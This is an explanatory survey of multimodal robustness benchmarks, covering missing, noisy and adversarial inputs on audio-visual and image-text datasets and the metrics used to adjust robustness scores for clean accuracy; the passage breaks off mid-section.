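# Benchmarks for multimodal robustness: missing, noisy and adversarial inputs on audio-visual and image-text datasets

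## What a multimodal robustness test measures

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in two or more kinds of input, called modalities, at once, such as the sound and pictures of a video, or a photograph and its caption. Researchers usually train and score these models on examples in which every modality is present and unaltered. Outside the laboratory, microphones fail, wind drowns out speech, and some people alter inputs to fool a model. A robustness test measures how much of its score a model keeps when its inputs are damaged in these ways. The researcher deletes a modality, adds noise to it, or computes a small change meant to cause an error, then compares the new score with the score on the original data.

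### From a clip to a label

*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021) studies attacks on audio-visual models using a version of Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of ten-second YouTube clips. This version covers 27 human actions, such as chopping wood. The paper's network is simple enough to follow from input to output.

The network takes six seconds of sound from the clip and the single video frame at the middle of those six seconds. The recording has 11,025 measurements a second, so the sound is a list of about 66,000 numbers. An audio encoder, built from eight layers of small learned filters that slide along this list, reduces it to 512 numbers, called features. A video encoder, the standard image network ResNet18, reduces the frame to another 512 features. The network joins the two lists end to end, and a classifier computes 27 weighted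 sums of the resulting 1,024 numbers, one for each action. The network predicts the action with the highest sum.

Joining the lists is the fusion step, where a model combines its modalities. Designers can also place this step elsewhere in a model. In *MULTIBENCH*, a collection of 15 multimodal datasets with shared testing code, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) call fusion early when a model joins the raw inputs before processing them, and late when it joins the features of separate encoders. By that definition, Tian and Xu's network is a late-fusion model. In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) use the same two terms for fusion at the first and at the last layer of a transformer, a network that treats words and image patches as one sequence. In both usages, early means near the input and late means near the output.

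Tian and Xu also trained one network on sound alone and another on frames alone. Networks like these, which use a single modality, are called unimodal baselines. The sound-only network labelled 35.99% of the test clips correctly, the frame-only network 66.08%, and the network with both 72.42%. Video is the dominant modality on this dataset because it gives most of the score by itself. The term can also mean the modality a particular model mostly relies on. The balance between modalities varies by dataset. Ma and colleagues found text dominant on two image-text datasets, MM-IMDb (film posters and plots) and UPMC Food-101 (dishes), but image and text about equally important on Hateful Memes.

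### The scores and what guessing earns

A score means little until one knows what a model could earn without looking at the input. Four metrics recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of examples that the model labels correctly, and uniform guessing among k classes earns 1/k, or 3.7% with 27 actions. (Always naming the commonest class can earn more when the classes are unequal in size.)
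- AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example, say a hateful meme, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing earns 50%.
- Macro F1 takes for each class the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's picks are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it picks), then averages over classes with equal weight; guessing has no fixed value, because the result depends on how common each class is and how often the guesser picks it.
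- Mean average precision, or mAP, ranks all examples by the model's score for a class, averages the precision at each true case in the ranking, and then averages over classes; a random ranking earns roughly the share of true cases, which differs from one dataset to another.

### Three ways to damage the sound

The simplest test removes the soundtrack from a clip of someone chopping wood and keeps the picture. This simulates a dead microphone, a broken connection, or withheld data. Ma and colleagues cite social-network users who decline to share their location and patients who refuse a risky examination. Nobody in these cases is trying to make the model fail, so experimenters typically choose at random which examples will lose a modality. *Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition* (2023) defines the missing rate as the share of incomplete examples in the whole dataset.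 Random selection is convenient but sometimes a poor assumption, because patients who refuse an examination may well differ in health from those who accept it.

Deletion also leaves a gap to fill, because the classifier requires 1,024 numbers. The experimenter can feed silence to the audio encoder or replace its 512 features with zeros. These choices can give different scores, because an encoder may well turn silence into nonzero features. With a transformer, the designer can instead mask the absent part of the sequence so that it doesn't affect the rest of the computation.

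A noise test keeps the soundtrack but degrades it. Liang and colleagues describe adding a random number with mean zero to every number in the recording, with a wider spread of random numbers making the noise stronger. They attribute such damage to imperfect recording devices, background sounds and lost stretches of a recording. This kind of damage is called corruption, and its strength on a fixed scale is called severity. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) mixes in real recordings instead, and damages sound and picture together. Its rain corruption puts drops on the frames and adds hard rainfall to the soundtrack. This seems more realistic, since a storm affects both the camera and the microphone. None of these corruptions depend on the model being tested, so the experimenter can create them without examining the network's internals.

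An adversarial test assumes an opponent. In Tian and Xu's version the opponent knows the network's structure and all its weights, and can therefore compute its loss L, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The opponent looks for changes δ_a to the sound and δ_v to the frame that

maximise L(x_a + δ_a, x_v + δ_v, y), subject to ‖δ_a‖ ≤ ε_a and ‖δ_v‖ ≤ ε_v,

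where x_a and x_v are the original sound and frame, y is the correct label, and the two values of ε are the perturbation budgets, which keep the changes too small for a person to notice. Setting ε_v to zero confines the attack to the sound. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack that Tian and Xu use, works out for each number in the recording whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves every number by the full ε in the harmful direction.

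A rough calculation shows why an adversarial change can do so much more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose that all 66,150 numbers in the recording affect the loss equally and that the effects of small changes simply add up. If each number moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is the square root of 66,150, or about 257, times the effect of a single move. If every number moves in the harmful direction, the total is 66,150 times that effect, or about 257 times the typical random total. Real networks are less uniform and less linear than this, but the calculation makes it unsurprising that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) reports from earlier work.

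*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average-case performance over a set of corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance under small changes tailored to it. Neither measure can replace the other, and which one matters depends on the use. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) notes that speech-recognition researchers pay more attention to street noise, chatter and wind than to adversarial audio, because the everyday sounds are always present and remain an unsolved problem. For a filter that detects hateful memes, adversarial robustness matters because the people who post the memes have a reason to evade it.

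### Why a second modality can help or hurt

People usually hope that a second modality will serve as a backup. In Tian and Xu's classifier, the frame could do so when the sound is missing but fail to when the sound is attacked. The classifier computes weighted sums, so the total for each action is a contribution from the sound plus a contribution from the frame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sound gives 3 points to "chopping wood" and 1 to "tap dancing", and the frame gives 4 and 2. Chopping wood wins by 7 to 3. If the sound features are replaced with zeros, it still wins by 4 to 2. But if an attacker alters the sound until it gives 0 to chopping wood and 6 to tap dancing, tap dancing wins by 8 to 4, even with the frame unchanged.

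Damaged input can be worse than no input. Liaqat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) make this point in general terms in *Multimodal Learning Under Imperfect Data Conditions*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed. They write that a corrupted modality looks present but supplies misleading or conflicting information, which makes the problem harder to detect.

When Tian and Xu attacked only the sound with the fast gradient sign method, their audio-visual network's accuracy fell from 72.42% to 33.38% in their comparison of attacks, and to 36.40% in their comparison of defences. The frame-only network stayed at 66.08% because it takes no sound. Adding sound therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points on clean clips but lowered it by about 30 under this attack. Using only frames does not protect against attacks on the picture.

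Simply deleting some of the inputs can also hurt performance. Ma and colleagues trained an image-text transformer on complete examples from MM-IMDb, then tested it with text for only 30% of the films. Its macro F1 was 31.2, against 35.0 for a version trained and tested on images alone. The two-modality model did worse even though it had the same images plus some text, probably because it had learned to depend on the text that was now missing. In the same experiment on Hateful Memes, the two-modality model did better, with an AUROC of 60.2 against 56.3 for images alone.

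Clean accuracy can't predict how a network will behave when an input is missing or forged, because a clean test set contains neither situation. For example, one network might answer "chopping wood" when either the sound or the picture points to it, and another only when both agree. Both are right every time on complete clips with a clear sound and a clear picture, so their scores are identical. Without the sound, only the first network still gives the answer. But a forged sound of tap dancing would give the first network evidence for a false label, which the second would reject.

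### The common protocol

Most studies therefore train a model, score it on the clean test set, and compare that score with its scores on altered copies of the same set. Because the clips are the same, a lower score cannot come from a harder selection of clips. Ma and colleagues compare a "full" test set with a "missing" one. Liang and colleagues add noise to test data at levels from 0 to 1 and plot the scores as a curve. Maharana and colleagues make 75 damaged copies of each test set, from 15 corruptions at five severities, and run models on them without changing any weights.

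"Clean" in this setting means unaltered, not necessarily high-quality. Tian and Xu warn that the sound and picture may not be fully related in some Kinetics-Sounds clips, and AV-MNIST, a dataset of spoken and handwritten digits, includes background noise that was deliberately added to the original recordings.

Adversarial tests follow the same routine, except that an attacker who uses a network's own weights produces clips made for that network. Two networks in the same comparison therefore face different altered data, whereas a clip with rain on the soundtrack is a fixed file that every laboratory can run its models on. Scores can also fall below the level of random guessing. Under a stronger, multi-step attack on the frames alone, Tian and Xu's network scored 1.55%, less than half of what random guessing would score, because the attack pushes the answer away from the correct label.

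Percentage drops from the clean score can be misleading when datasets use different metrics, because guessing may score much higher on one metric than on another. Ma and colleagues report that when text was withheld from 70% of test examples, their model lost 14.2% of its clean score on Hateful Memes and 28.3% on UPMC Food-101. The Hateful Memes score is an AUROC, on which guessing gives 50. The model's score fell by 10.0 points from 70.2, so it lost about half of its 20.2-point advantage over guessing. On Food-101, where guessing among 101 dishes gives about 1%, the same calculation gives a loss of about 29%, so adjusting for chance reverses the order of the two datasets.

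What a study's scores mean also depends on whether the training data contained the damage. Liang and colleagues train on clean data and add noise only at test time, so their scores show how well a model copes with noise it was not trained on. Ma and colleagues begin the same way, but then propose a remedy, which is to train the model to answer from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both. *Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition* includes set-ups in which text is missing from 70% of the examples in both training and testing, and *Buffer replay enhances the robustness of multimodal learning under missing-modality* (2025) also trains its models on incomplete data.

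Both designs are legitimate. An engineer who knows that a microphone will often fail should train for it and test at the same failure rate. But it is a mistake to credit the whole difference between scores from the two designs to the model's architecture. Training may also help only with the failures it covers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* cites work in which fine-tuning on particular corruptions did not generalise, and Tian and Xu caution that a model trained on some attacks may still fail against attacks it has not seen.

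## The datasets and how they were built

Robustness results depend on the dataset as well as the model. If a model can get most of its score on a dataset from text alone, deleting the images will lower that score only slightly, even if the model handles missing inputs badly on other datasets. Two papers can also use the same dataset name for different sets of examples.

Most of these datasets contain no naturally incomplete examples. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme et al., 2025) points out that curators often discard incomplete examples, which assumes that the discarded ones resemble the rest. MM-IMDb, for instance, started from a list of about 27,000 films, and its creators dropped those without a poster, which left 25,959. To test how a model handles a missing poster, a researcher must therefore delete the poster from a film that has one.

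### AV-MNIST

Each example in AV-MNIST combines a small image of a handwritten digit, from 0 to 9, with a recording of someone saying that digit. *CentralNet* (Vielzeuf, Lechervy and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset to compare fusion methods. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the recordings come from the Free Spoken Digit Dataset. The writer and the speaker in each pair are unconnected, because the images and recordings were matched only by digit.

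The original MNIST images are too easy for this purpose. LeNet5, a small image network, misreads only 95 of the 10,000 test images, so adding sound could raise its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Vielzeuf and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis to remove 75% of what they call the image's energy. This method finds a set of fixed patterns that add up, with different weights, to any image in the collection. A pattern's energy is roughly how much of the variation between images it accounts for, and they kept only patterns holding 25% of the total.

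They also mixed the recordings with everyday noises from the ESC-50 collection. They did this partly because there were fewer spoken digits than written ones, and adding different noises to the same recording produced enough examples to match MNIST's 55,000 training and 10,000 test images. According to Liang and colleagues, the noise was also meant to make the task harder, so that a model couldn't rely on either modality alone and had to use both.

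The "clean" version of AV-MNIST is therefore already degraded, and any noise an experimenter adds comes on top of the noise already there. The builders also deliberately kept the unimodal baselines low. In the original paper, a network given only images scored 72.8%, one given only sound scored 86.1%, and the paper's fusion network, CentralNet, scored 95.0%.

The gain probably comes from combining two networks that make different mistakes. Since the pairing ignores everything except the digit, their mistakes should be close to independent. The image network is wrong on 27.2% of examples and the sound network on 13.9%, so both should be wrong on about 3.8%, which is not far from CentralNet's error of 5.0%. A weighted average of the two networks' scores already reaches 94.7% accuracy, so the dataset leaves little room to tell a sophisticated fusion method from a simple one. This independence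 suits tests that damage one modality, because the other still carries separate evidence. The dataset is less suitable for studying a storm that affects camera and microphone together, because only the label links the images and sounds.

Liang and colleagues rebuilt AV-MNIST for MultiBench, setting aside 5,000 further examples for validation. Nobody had released the original preprocessing code, so they used another group's script, and they warn against comparing scores on their version directly with AV-MNIST scores in other papers. One seemingly minor difference they mention is whether the image keeps at most or at least 25% of its energy. If, to use invented numbers, the first three patterns hold 23% and the fourth holds another 6%, the first rule keeps 23% and the second keeps 29%. Builders can also choose different settings for mixing in the noise.

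A ranking of fusion methods that pooled scores from the *CentralNet* and MultiBench papers would be nearly meaningless. The fusion methods compared in *CentralNet* range from 93.7% to 95.0%, a spread of 1.3 points, while the best scores on the two versions of the dataset are 22.2 points apart. On the MultiBench version, the best multimodal score is 72.8%, the same as the original image-only network scored. The better of the two unimodal scores is 65.1%, so sound alone must have scored at least 21 points less than in the original. The two papers' networks also differ, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

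Some researchers build their own digit datasets instead. *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020) describes one made from the same two sources. The researchers added white noise to both image and sound at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the signal relative to the noise), so the difficulty of each modality can be set separately. They divided the images and recordings into training, validation and test sets before pairing them. This keeps a recording used in training from reappearing in the test set with a different image, which is a risk when a small set of recordings has to supply many examples.

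### Kinetics-Sounds and its versions

Kinetics is a collection of ten-second YouTube clips of human actions. Its builders drew up a list of actions, searched YouTube for candidate clips, and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label them. The edition with 400 actions has 306,245 clips, each from a different video. Kinetics-Sounds is a subset of actions that can be heard as well as seen, and three papers in this literature each use a different version of it.

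Tian and Xu's version has 27 classes and 15,516 clips, split into 9,309 for training, 3,104 for validation and 3,103 for testing. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) uses 34 classes, with 22,107 clips for training and 1,504 for validation. Kinetics-2C, the version Maharana and colleagues made for their corruption tests, has 32 classes and 3,111 test clips.

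Some of this variation arises because uploaders delete videos or make them private, so a laboratory that downloads the dataset later gets fewer clips. Tian and Xu note that some videos in the subset were no longer online, and Maharana and colleagues filtered out dead links. AudioSet, a much larger YouTube dataset, shows how large the loss might be. Li and colleagues report a test set of 20,126 clips, while the copy that Maharana and colleagues corrupted has 16,742, or 17% fewer.

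The researchers must also have selected their classes differently, because vanished videos can't explain all the differences between the versions. Each Kinetics action has at least 400 clips, so seven whole actions are very unlikely to have disappeared, and Tian and Xu describe their copy as only slightly smaller than the original. The 2022 version also has about 8,000 more clips than the 2021 version.

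The losses may also change which kinds of clips remain. For example, if copyright claims remove videos with commercial music, later copies of the dataset will contain fewer clips of people dancing to recognisable songs. Writing about curation generally, Choi and colleagues question the assumption that missing examples are like the ones that remain.

Clean scores vary widely between the versions. Tian and Xu's audio-visual network scored 72.42%, and Li and colleagues' scored 86.5%, even with more action classes. Li and colleagues had more than twice as many training clips, and their network processed moving video while Tian and Xu's used a single frame, so the 14-point difference can't be attributed to a better fusion method.

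For Kinetics-2C, Maharana and colleagues report each model's score under corruption and its drop from the clean score, so the clean score is the sum of the two. Three models trained on Kinetics-Sounds have clean scores of 78.1%, 86.0% and 88.1%. Three general-purpose models that weren't trained on these labels have clean scores between 51.0% and 52.7%. Clean scores on the same clips can therefore differ by 37 points.

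Tian and Xu's unimodal baselines showed that sound is the weaker modality in Kinetics-Sounds. Li and colleagues left out an audio-only comparison on this dataset because they considered audio-only performance too low to be representative. The dataset suits tests that damage the picture, or that measure whether bad sound worsens the performance of a model that has a good picture. Deleting the sound is a mild test, since a model that ignored sound would pass it.

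MultiBench includes Kinetics-S, which is easy to mistake for Kinetics-Sounds. Liang and colleagues randomly picked five of the 400 Kinetics actions (archery, breakdancing, crying, dining and singing) to make a dataset small enough to train a model on in about two hours. They kept all 2,624 clips of these actions, with 2,112 for training, 171 for validation and 341 for testing. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time, compared with about 3% on any of the Kinetics-Sounds versions.

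The best unimodal score on Kinetics-S is 56.5%, and the best multimodal score is 56.1%. Methods borrowed from other research areas scored no higher than 23.7%, which is close to guessing. Since combining modalities doesn't improve the score even on clean clips, a robustness test on Kinetics-S would show little about the value of a second modality. On the full set of 400 actions, combining modalities raises the score slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%.

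### AVE, MIT-MUSIC, VGGSound and AudioSet

Yapeng Tian and colleagues released AVE, short for audio-visual event, in 2018. It contains 4,143 ten-second videos from AudioSet in 28 event classes, with 3,339 for training, 402 for validation and 402 for testing. Annotators marked the seconds in which an event is both visible and audible. These labels make AVE well suited to testing damage to part of a clip, such as a microphone that cuts out for two seconds. They also let researchers report accuracy per second or per video, and the two figures are not comparable.

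MIT-MUSIC is a smaller dataset. Tian and Xu used its 520 videos of solo performances on 11 instruments, split at random into 312 for training, 104 for validation and 104 for testing. The sound and picture are well synchronised, unlike in some Kinetics-Sounds clips, so experimenters can be more confident that a failure comes from the attack and not from a mismatched soundtrack. Their network scored 88.46% with both modalities, 81.73% with frames alone and 59.62% with sound alone. On the 104 test videos, these scores correspond to 92, 85 and 62 correct answers, so adding sound to the frames produced only seven more correct answers.

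VGGSound and AudioSet are large enough for tests with hundreds of classes. VGGSound has 309 classes, and Maharana and colleagues used about 200,000 of its clips to train one of their models. Their corrupted version, VGGSound-2C, has 14,046 test clips. For the models trained on VGGSound's labels, adding the accuracy drops back to the corrupted scores, as for Kinetics-2C, gives clean accuracies of 61.9% to 65.8%.

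AudioSet has about two million ten-second clips, or some 5,800 hours, labelled with 527 types of sound event. A clip can have several labels, so researchers report mean average precision instead of accuracy. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a sound-only model scored 0.383 and an audio-visual model 0.427. The sound-only model therefore reached about 90% of the audio-visual score, compared with about half in Tian and Xu's experiments on Kinetics-Sounds. Removing the audio is a far harsher test on AudioSet, and doing well without it on Kinetics-Sounds is very little evidence of robustness.

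### Hateful Memes

Facebook AI released Hateful Memes in 2020 for a competition, which drew 3,173 participants according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020). The dataset contains more than 10,000 newly made memes, each an image with a short text, and the task is to separate the hateful ones from the rest. Three annotators rated each meme from 1 (definitely hateful) to 3 (definitely not hateful), and the builders combined the ratings into a single yes-or-no label.

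A meme can be hateful even when its text and image are harmless separately. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of the phrase "love the way you smell today", which becomes hateful next to a picture of a skunk. To stop models from relying on one modality, *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) adds benign confounders, which it defines as minimal replacements of the image or the text that turn a hateful meme into a harmless one. For example, one could replace the skunk with a rose, or keep the skunk and change the phrase to "skunks come out at night".

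A text-only model must give the same answer for the skunk and rose memes because their words are identical, so it gets one of them wrong. An image-only model likewise gets one of the two skunk memes wrong because they share an image. The confounders also weaken accidental clues in the data. The builders were concerned that, without them, words such as "black" and "white" might be so strongly associated with hate speech that a model could learn to classify memes by those words alone.

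In the original Hateful Memes development and test sets, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the image and text are combined, and another 10% are hateful through one modality alone, almost always the text. Confounders with replaced text make up 20%, confounders with a replaced image another 20%, and random harmless memes the last 10%. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports these figures and uses "image confounder" for a pair that shares an image. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) uses "text confounder" for the same case, a meme whose text has changed, so it is safer to say which part the builders replaced.

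*The Hateful Memes Challenge* concludes that a system has to be multimodal to solve the task. That is true of solving it completely, but a text-only model could still reach at most 80% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. This limit assumes that every meme that is hateful only when its image and text are combined has exactly one confounder. In that case, 20% of the memes are confounders that share their text with a hateful meme. A text-only model must misclassify one meme in each of these pairs, but it could classify all the others correctly.

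*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* reports that the dataset's builders made most of the hateful memes harmless by replacing the text with a description of the image. Plain descriptions may well read differently from jokes, so a text-only model could learn to use the wording as a clue to the label. The paper also observes that many of the baseline models are biased towards the text.

In practice, unimodal models score far below that ceiling. Ma and colleagues report that ViLT, the image-text transformer they tested, has an AUROC of 56.3 on images alone, 58.3 on text alone and 70.2 on both. They call the two modalities equally important because of these scores, but among the competition baselines in their table, text alone scores 62.7 and images alone 54.6. Given that 8-point gap, the balance seems to depend on the model as well as on the dataset. Combining the modalities helps a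 lot in both sets of results, and the best multimodal baseline in the table reaches 73.4.

These scores come from "test unseen", a test set of 2,000 memes that the organisers added later and deliberately made harder. It includes confounders that the organisers chose because VisualBERT, an image-text model, had misclassified them. The organisers call these confounders adversarial, but they are ordinary memes selected for difficulty, without computed perturbations. A score on this set doesn't measure quite the same thing as a score on the original test set, so a paper should state which one it used.

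Hateful Memes is well suited to testing whether a model combines its modalities, and to attacks that imitate someone trying to evade a filter. Results from deleting a modality need more careful interpretation. If an experimenter removes the text from the two skunk memes, they become the same picture with opposite labels, and no model could get both right. Part of any drop in the score therefore comes from how the dataset was built, and would remain even for an ideally robust model.

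### MM-IMDb and UPMC Food-101

Many image-text datasets were not built to require both modalities, and a model can get most of its performance from one. In MM-IMDb, a model assigns each film to one or more of 23 genres using its poster and plot summary. The dataset has 15,552 films for training, 2,608 for validation and 7,799 for testing, split so that each genre appears in roughly the same proportion in all three sets. Ma and colleagues report that ViLT reaches a macro F1 score of 35.0 with posters alone, 52.5 with text alone and 55.3 with both. The higher score for text is unsurprising, since plot summaries often come close to stating the genre.

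The posters add less when a model already does well on the text alone. Ma and colleagues also list scores for CentralNet, the fusion network from the paper that introduced AV-MNIST. It scored 45.9 on text alone and 56.1 on text and posters together, a gain of 10.2 points, compared with 2.8 for ViLT. The two networks' combined scores are within a point of each other, so the difference in gain comes mostly from ViLT's higher score on text alone. How far a model's score drops when the posters are missing will therefore partly reflect the quality of its text encoder.

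The task in UPMC Food-101 is to identify a dish, out of 101, from a picture and accompanying text. ViLT scored 71.5% on pictures alone, 84.4% on text alone and 92.0% on both. Text is the more useful input here too, but adding pictures cuts the error rate from 15.6% to 8.0%.

Both datasets suit tests that remove or garble the text, because a model's score depends most on the text. They are weak tests of robustness to bad images, especially MM-IMDb, where a model can keep most of its score without using the posters.

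### The datasets side by side

The table gives clean scores in each paper's own metric and lists splits in the order training, validation, test. The Kinetics-2C and VGGSound-2C scores are for the models trained on those datasets' labels.

| Dataset and source | Classes | Examples | Metric | Unimodal | Multimodal | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST, Vielzeuf and colleagues | 10 | 55,000 training, 10,000 test | Accuracy, % | Image 72.8, sound 86.1 | 95.0 | Deletion or noise in one modality |
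| AV-MNIST, Liang and colleagues | 10 | 55,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 | Accuracy, % | Best 65.1 | 72.8 | The same, within MultiBench only |
| Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu | 27 | 9,309 / 3,104 / 3,103 | Accuracy, % | Frame 66.08, sound 35.99 | 72.42 | Attacks on sound, picture or both |
| Kinetics-Sounds, Li and colleagues | 34 | 22,107 training, 1,504 validation | Accuracy, % | – | 86.5 | Attacks on moving video |
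| Kinetics-2C, Maharana and colleagues | 32 | 3,111 test | Accuracy, % | – | 78.1 to 88.1 | Joint corruption |
| Kinetics-S, Liang and colleagues | 5 | 2,112 / 171 / 341 | Accuracy, % | Best 56.5 | 56.1 | Quick trials of code |
| AVE | 28 | 3,339 / 402 / 402 | Accuracy, per second or per video | – | – | Damage to part of a clip |
| MIT-MUSIC, Tian and Xu | 11 | 312 / 104 / 104 | Accuracy, % | Frame 81.73, sound 59.62 | 88.46 | Attacks on well-synchronised clips |
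| VGGSound-2C, Maharana and colleagues | 309 | 14,046 test | Accuracy, % | – | 61.9 to 65.8 | Joint corruption with many classes |
| AudioSet, Li and colleagues | 527 | 1,998,999 training, 20,126 test | Mean average precision | Sound 0.383 | 0.427 | Damage to the sound |
| Hateful Memes, Ma and colleagues | 2 | Over 10,000, with 2,000 in "test unseen" | AUROC | Image 56.3, text 58.3 | 70.2 | Use of both modalities; evasion |
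| MM-IMDb, Ma and colleagues | 23 | 15,552 / 2,608 / 7,799 | Macro F1 | Image 35.0, text 52.5 | 55.3 | Missing or damaged text |
| UPMC Food-101, Ma and colleagues | 101 | – | Accuracy, % | Image 71.5, text 84.4 | 92.0 | Missing or damaged text |

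## How robustness scores are adjusted for clean accuracy

A model that scores well on clean data usually scores well on damaged data too, because it starts from a higher point. To tell whether damage also affects it less, researchers have to adjust for its clean score. Different adjustments can rank the same models in opposite orders, so calling one model "more robust" than another means little without specifying the score used.

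*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical classifiers. The first is right on 80% of a standard test set and 75% of a changed one, and the second is right on 90% and 76%. Taori and colleagues prefer to call the first more robust, since it loses 5 points and the second loses 14. But the second is still the better choice for labeling the changed images, because it gets slightly more of them right.

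### Raw scores and drops

If c is the clean score and t is the score under test, the absolute drop is c − t and the relative drop is (c − t)/c. For the two classifiers above, the relative drops are 6.3% and 15.6%.

Papers on multimodal models use the same quantities under other names. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, define a MultiModal Impact score, or MMI, which is the relative drop averaged over a set of perturbations. A lower MMI is better. For their corrupted audio-visual clips, Maharana and colleagues convert both drops into scores on which higher is better:

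absolute robustness α = 1 − (c − t)/100

relative robustness ρ = 1 − (c − t)/c

The formula for ρ simplifies to t/c, the share of the clean score that a model keeps, so ρ carries the same information as MMI.

The weakness of α is that it favors models with low clean scores, because they have few points to lose. Wav2CLIP, one of the general-purpose models that Maharana and colleagues tested, has a clean mean average precision of only 3.14 out of 100 on AudioSet. Under the strongest corruptions it falls to 1.74, yet its α of 0.98 is the highest of the five models tested on that dataset. Had it fallen to zero, its α would still have been 0.97. UAVM, a model trained on AudioSet's labels, falls from 47.57 to 31.91 and gets an α of only 0.84, although its score under corruption is still about 18 times Wav2CLIP's.

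The results on VGGSound-2C show how much the choice of score matters. The table covers four of the six models at the highest severity. Each clean accuracy is the corrupted accuracy plus the drop that Maharana and colleagues report.

| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Corrupted accuracy, % | α | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 65.50 | 35.54 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| EquiAV | 61.90 | 33.78 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
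| UAVM | 65.80 | 27.41 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| AudioCLIP | 26.78 | 11.14 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

CAV-MAE has the best corrupted accuracy, AudioCLIP the best α and EquiAV, narrowly, the best ρ, so any of the three could be described in an abstract as "the most robust model". The most informative comparison in the table is between UAVM and CAV-MAE, and it needs no adjustment. Their clean accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other, but CAV-MAE is 8 points better under corruption, so a difference in clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. Pairs with similar clean accuracy are worth looking for before using any adjusted score.

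The model with the smaller relative drop can also be the less accurate one on perturbed inputs. Qiu and colleagues tested how well models match images to captions, a task called retrieval, on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. They added up the recall percentages at several cut-offs. When they perturbed the images, CLIP without fine-tuning fell from 533.7 to an average of 499.2, and ALBEF, fine-tuned for the task, fell from 577.7 to 527.3. Their MMI scores are 6.5% and 8.7%. Qiu and colleagues conclude from these scores that CLIP without fine-tuning is more robust, although ALBEF's recall total on the perturbed images was still 28.1 points higher.

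Qiu and colleagues also list FID among the metrics that can go into MMI. FID measures the quality of generated images, and lower values are better. If typing errors in the prompts raise an image generator's FID from 20 to 30, the formula gives (20 − 30)/20, or −50%, which looks like a large improvement unless the reader reverses the sign.

### Measuring from the guessing level

A relative drop treats zero as the worst possible score, but a model that has lost all use of its input can still guess. A fairer version divides the loss by the part of the clean score that lies above the guessing level g:

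loss above guessing = (c − t)/(c − g)

In the missing-text test by Ma and colleagues, the score falls by 14.2% on Hateful Memes and 28.3% on Food-101. Measured as a share of the score above chance, the drops are 49.5% and 28.6%, which reverses the order of the two datasets. This second calculation isn't in their paper.

The correction can also reverse the order of two models on one dataset. Suppose one model's AUROC falls from 60 to 56 and another's from 90 to 80. The relative drops are 6.7% and 11.1%, so the weaker model looks more robust. Subtracting the chance level of 50 from each score first changes the drops to 40% and 25%, so the stronger model then looks more robust.

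MM-IMDb scores are harder to correct because macro F1 has no fixed guessing level. Assigning every genre to every film would find all the true cases, so the F1 for a genre covering a share p of the films would be 2p/(1 + p), or about 18 when p is 10%. Ma and colleagues' model fell from 55.3 to 31.2. It therefore lost at least 43.6% of its score above guessing. This loss exceeds the one on Hateful Memes if guessing scores more than about 6.6, which is plausible but would have to be measured.

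Like guessing, the score of a model trained and tested on images alone is a sensible zero point, because a model missing its text still has the image. Using it means dividing the loss by what the text had added, which is the clean score minus the image-only score. The last two columns are again calculated from Ma and colleagues' figures.

| Dataset | Clean score | Text for 30% of examples | Relative drop | Loss above guessing | Loss above image-only model |
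|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 14.2% | 49.5% | 71.9% |
| UPMC Food-101 | 91.9 | 65.9 | 28.3% | 28.6% | 127.5% |
| MM-IMDb | 55.3 | 31.2 | 43.6% | At least 43.6% | 118.7% |

Food-101 has the smallest loss when measured against guessing and the largest when measured against the image-only model. A figure above 100% means the model did worse than the image-only model, even though it still had text for three examples in ten. This last column is probably the most useful for an engineer deciding whether to add text to an image classifier.

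Both corrections magnify measurement error, especially when they divide by a small number. If the model's test score on Hateful Memes had been one point higher, the relative drop would have changed by 1.4 percentage points and the loss above guessing by 5. For a model with a clean AUROC of 52, a one-point error would shift the loss above guessing by 50 percentage points, so it makes little sense to compute this loss for a model that barely beats guessing.

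### Areas between curves

A single test score depends on how much noise the experimenter happened to add. In MultiBench, Liang and colleagues instead test each model at noise levels σ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and plot its accuracy as a curve. They compare every model f with the same baseline, a simple late-fusion network that they call LF, because it is the most basic method that they ran on all their datasets. Their relative robustness is the area between the two curves:

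τ(f) = ∫ [acc_σ(f) − acc_σ(LF)] dσ, with σ running from 0 to 1

For effective robustness, they first shift the baseline's curve so that it starts at the model's own clean accuracy. They call the shifted curve β_LF and measure the area again:

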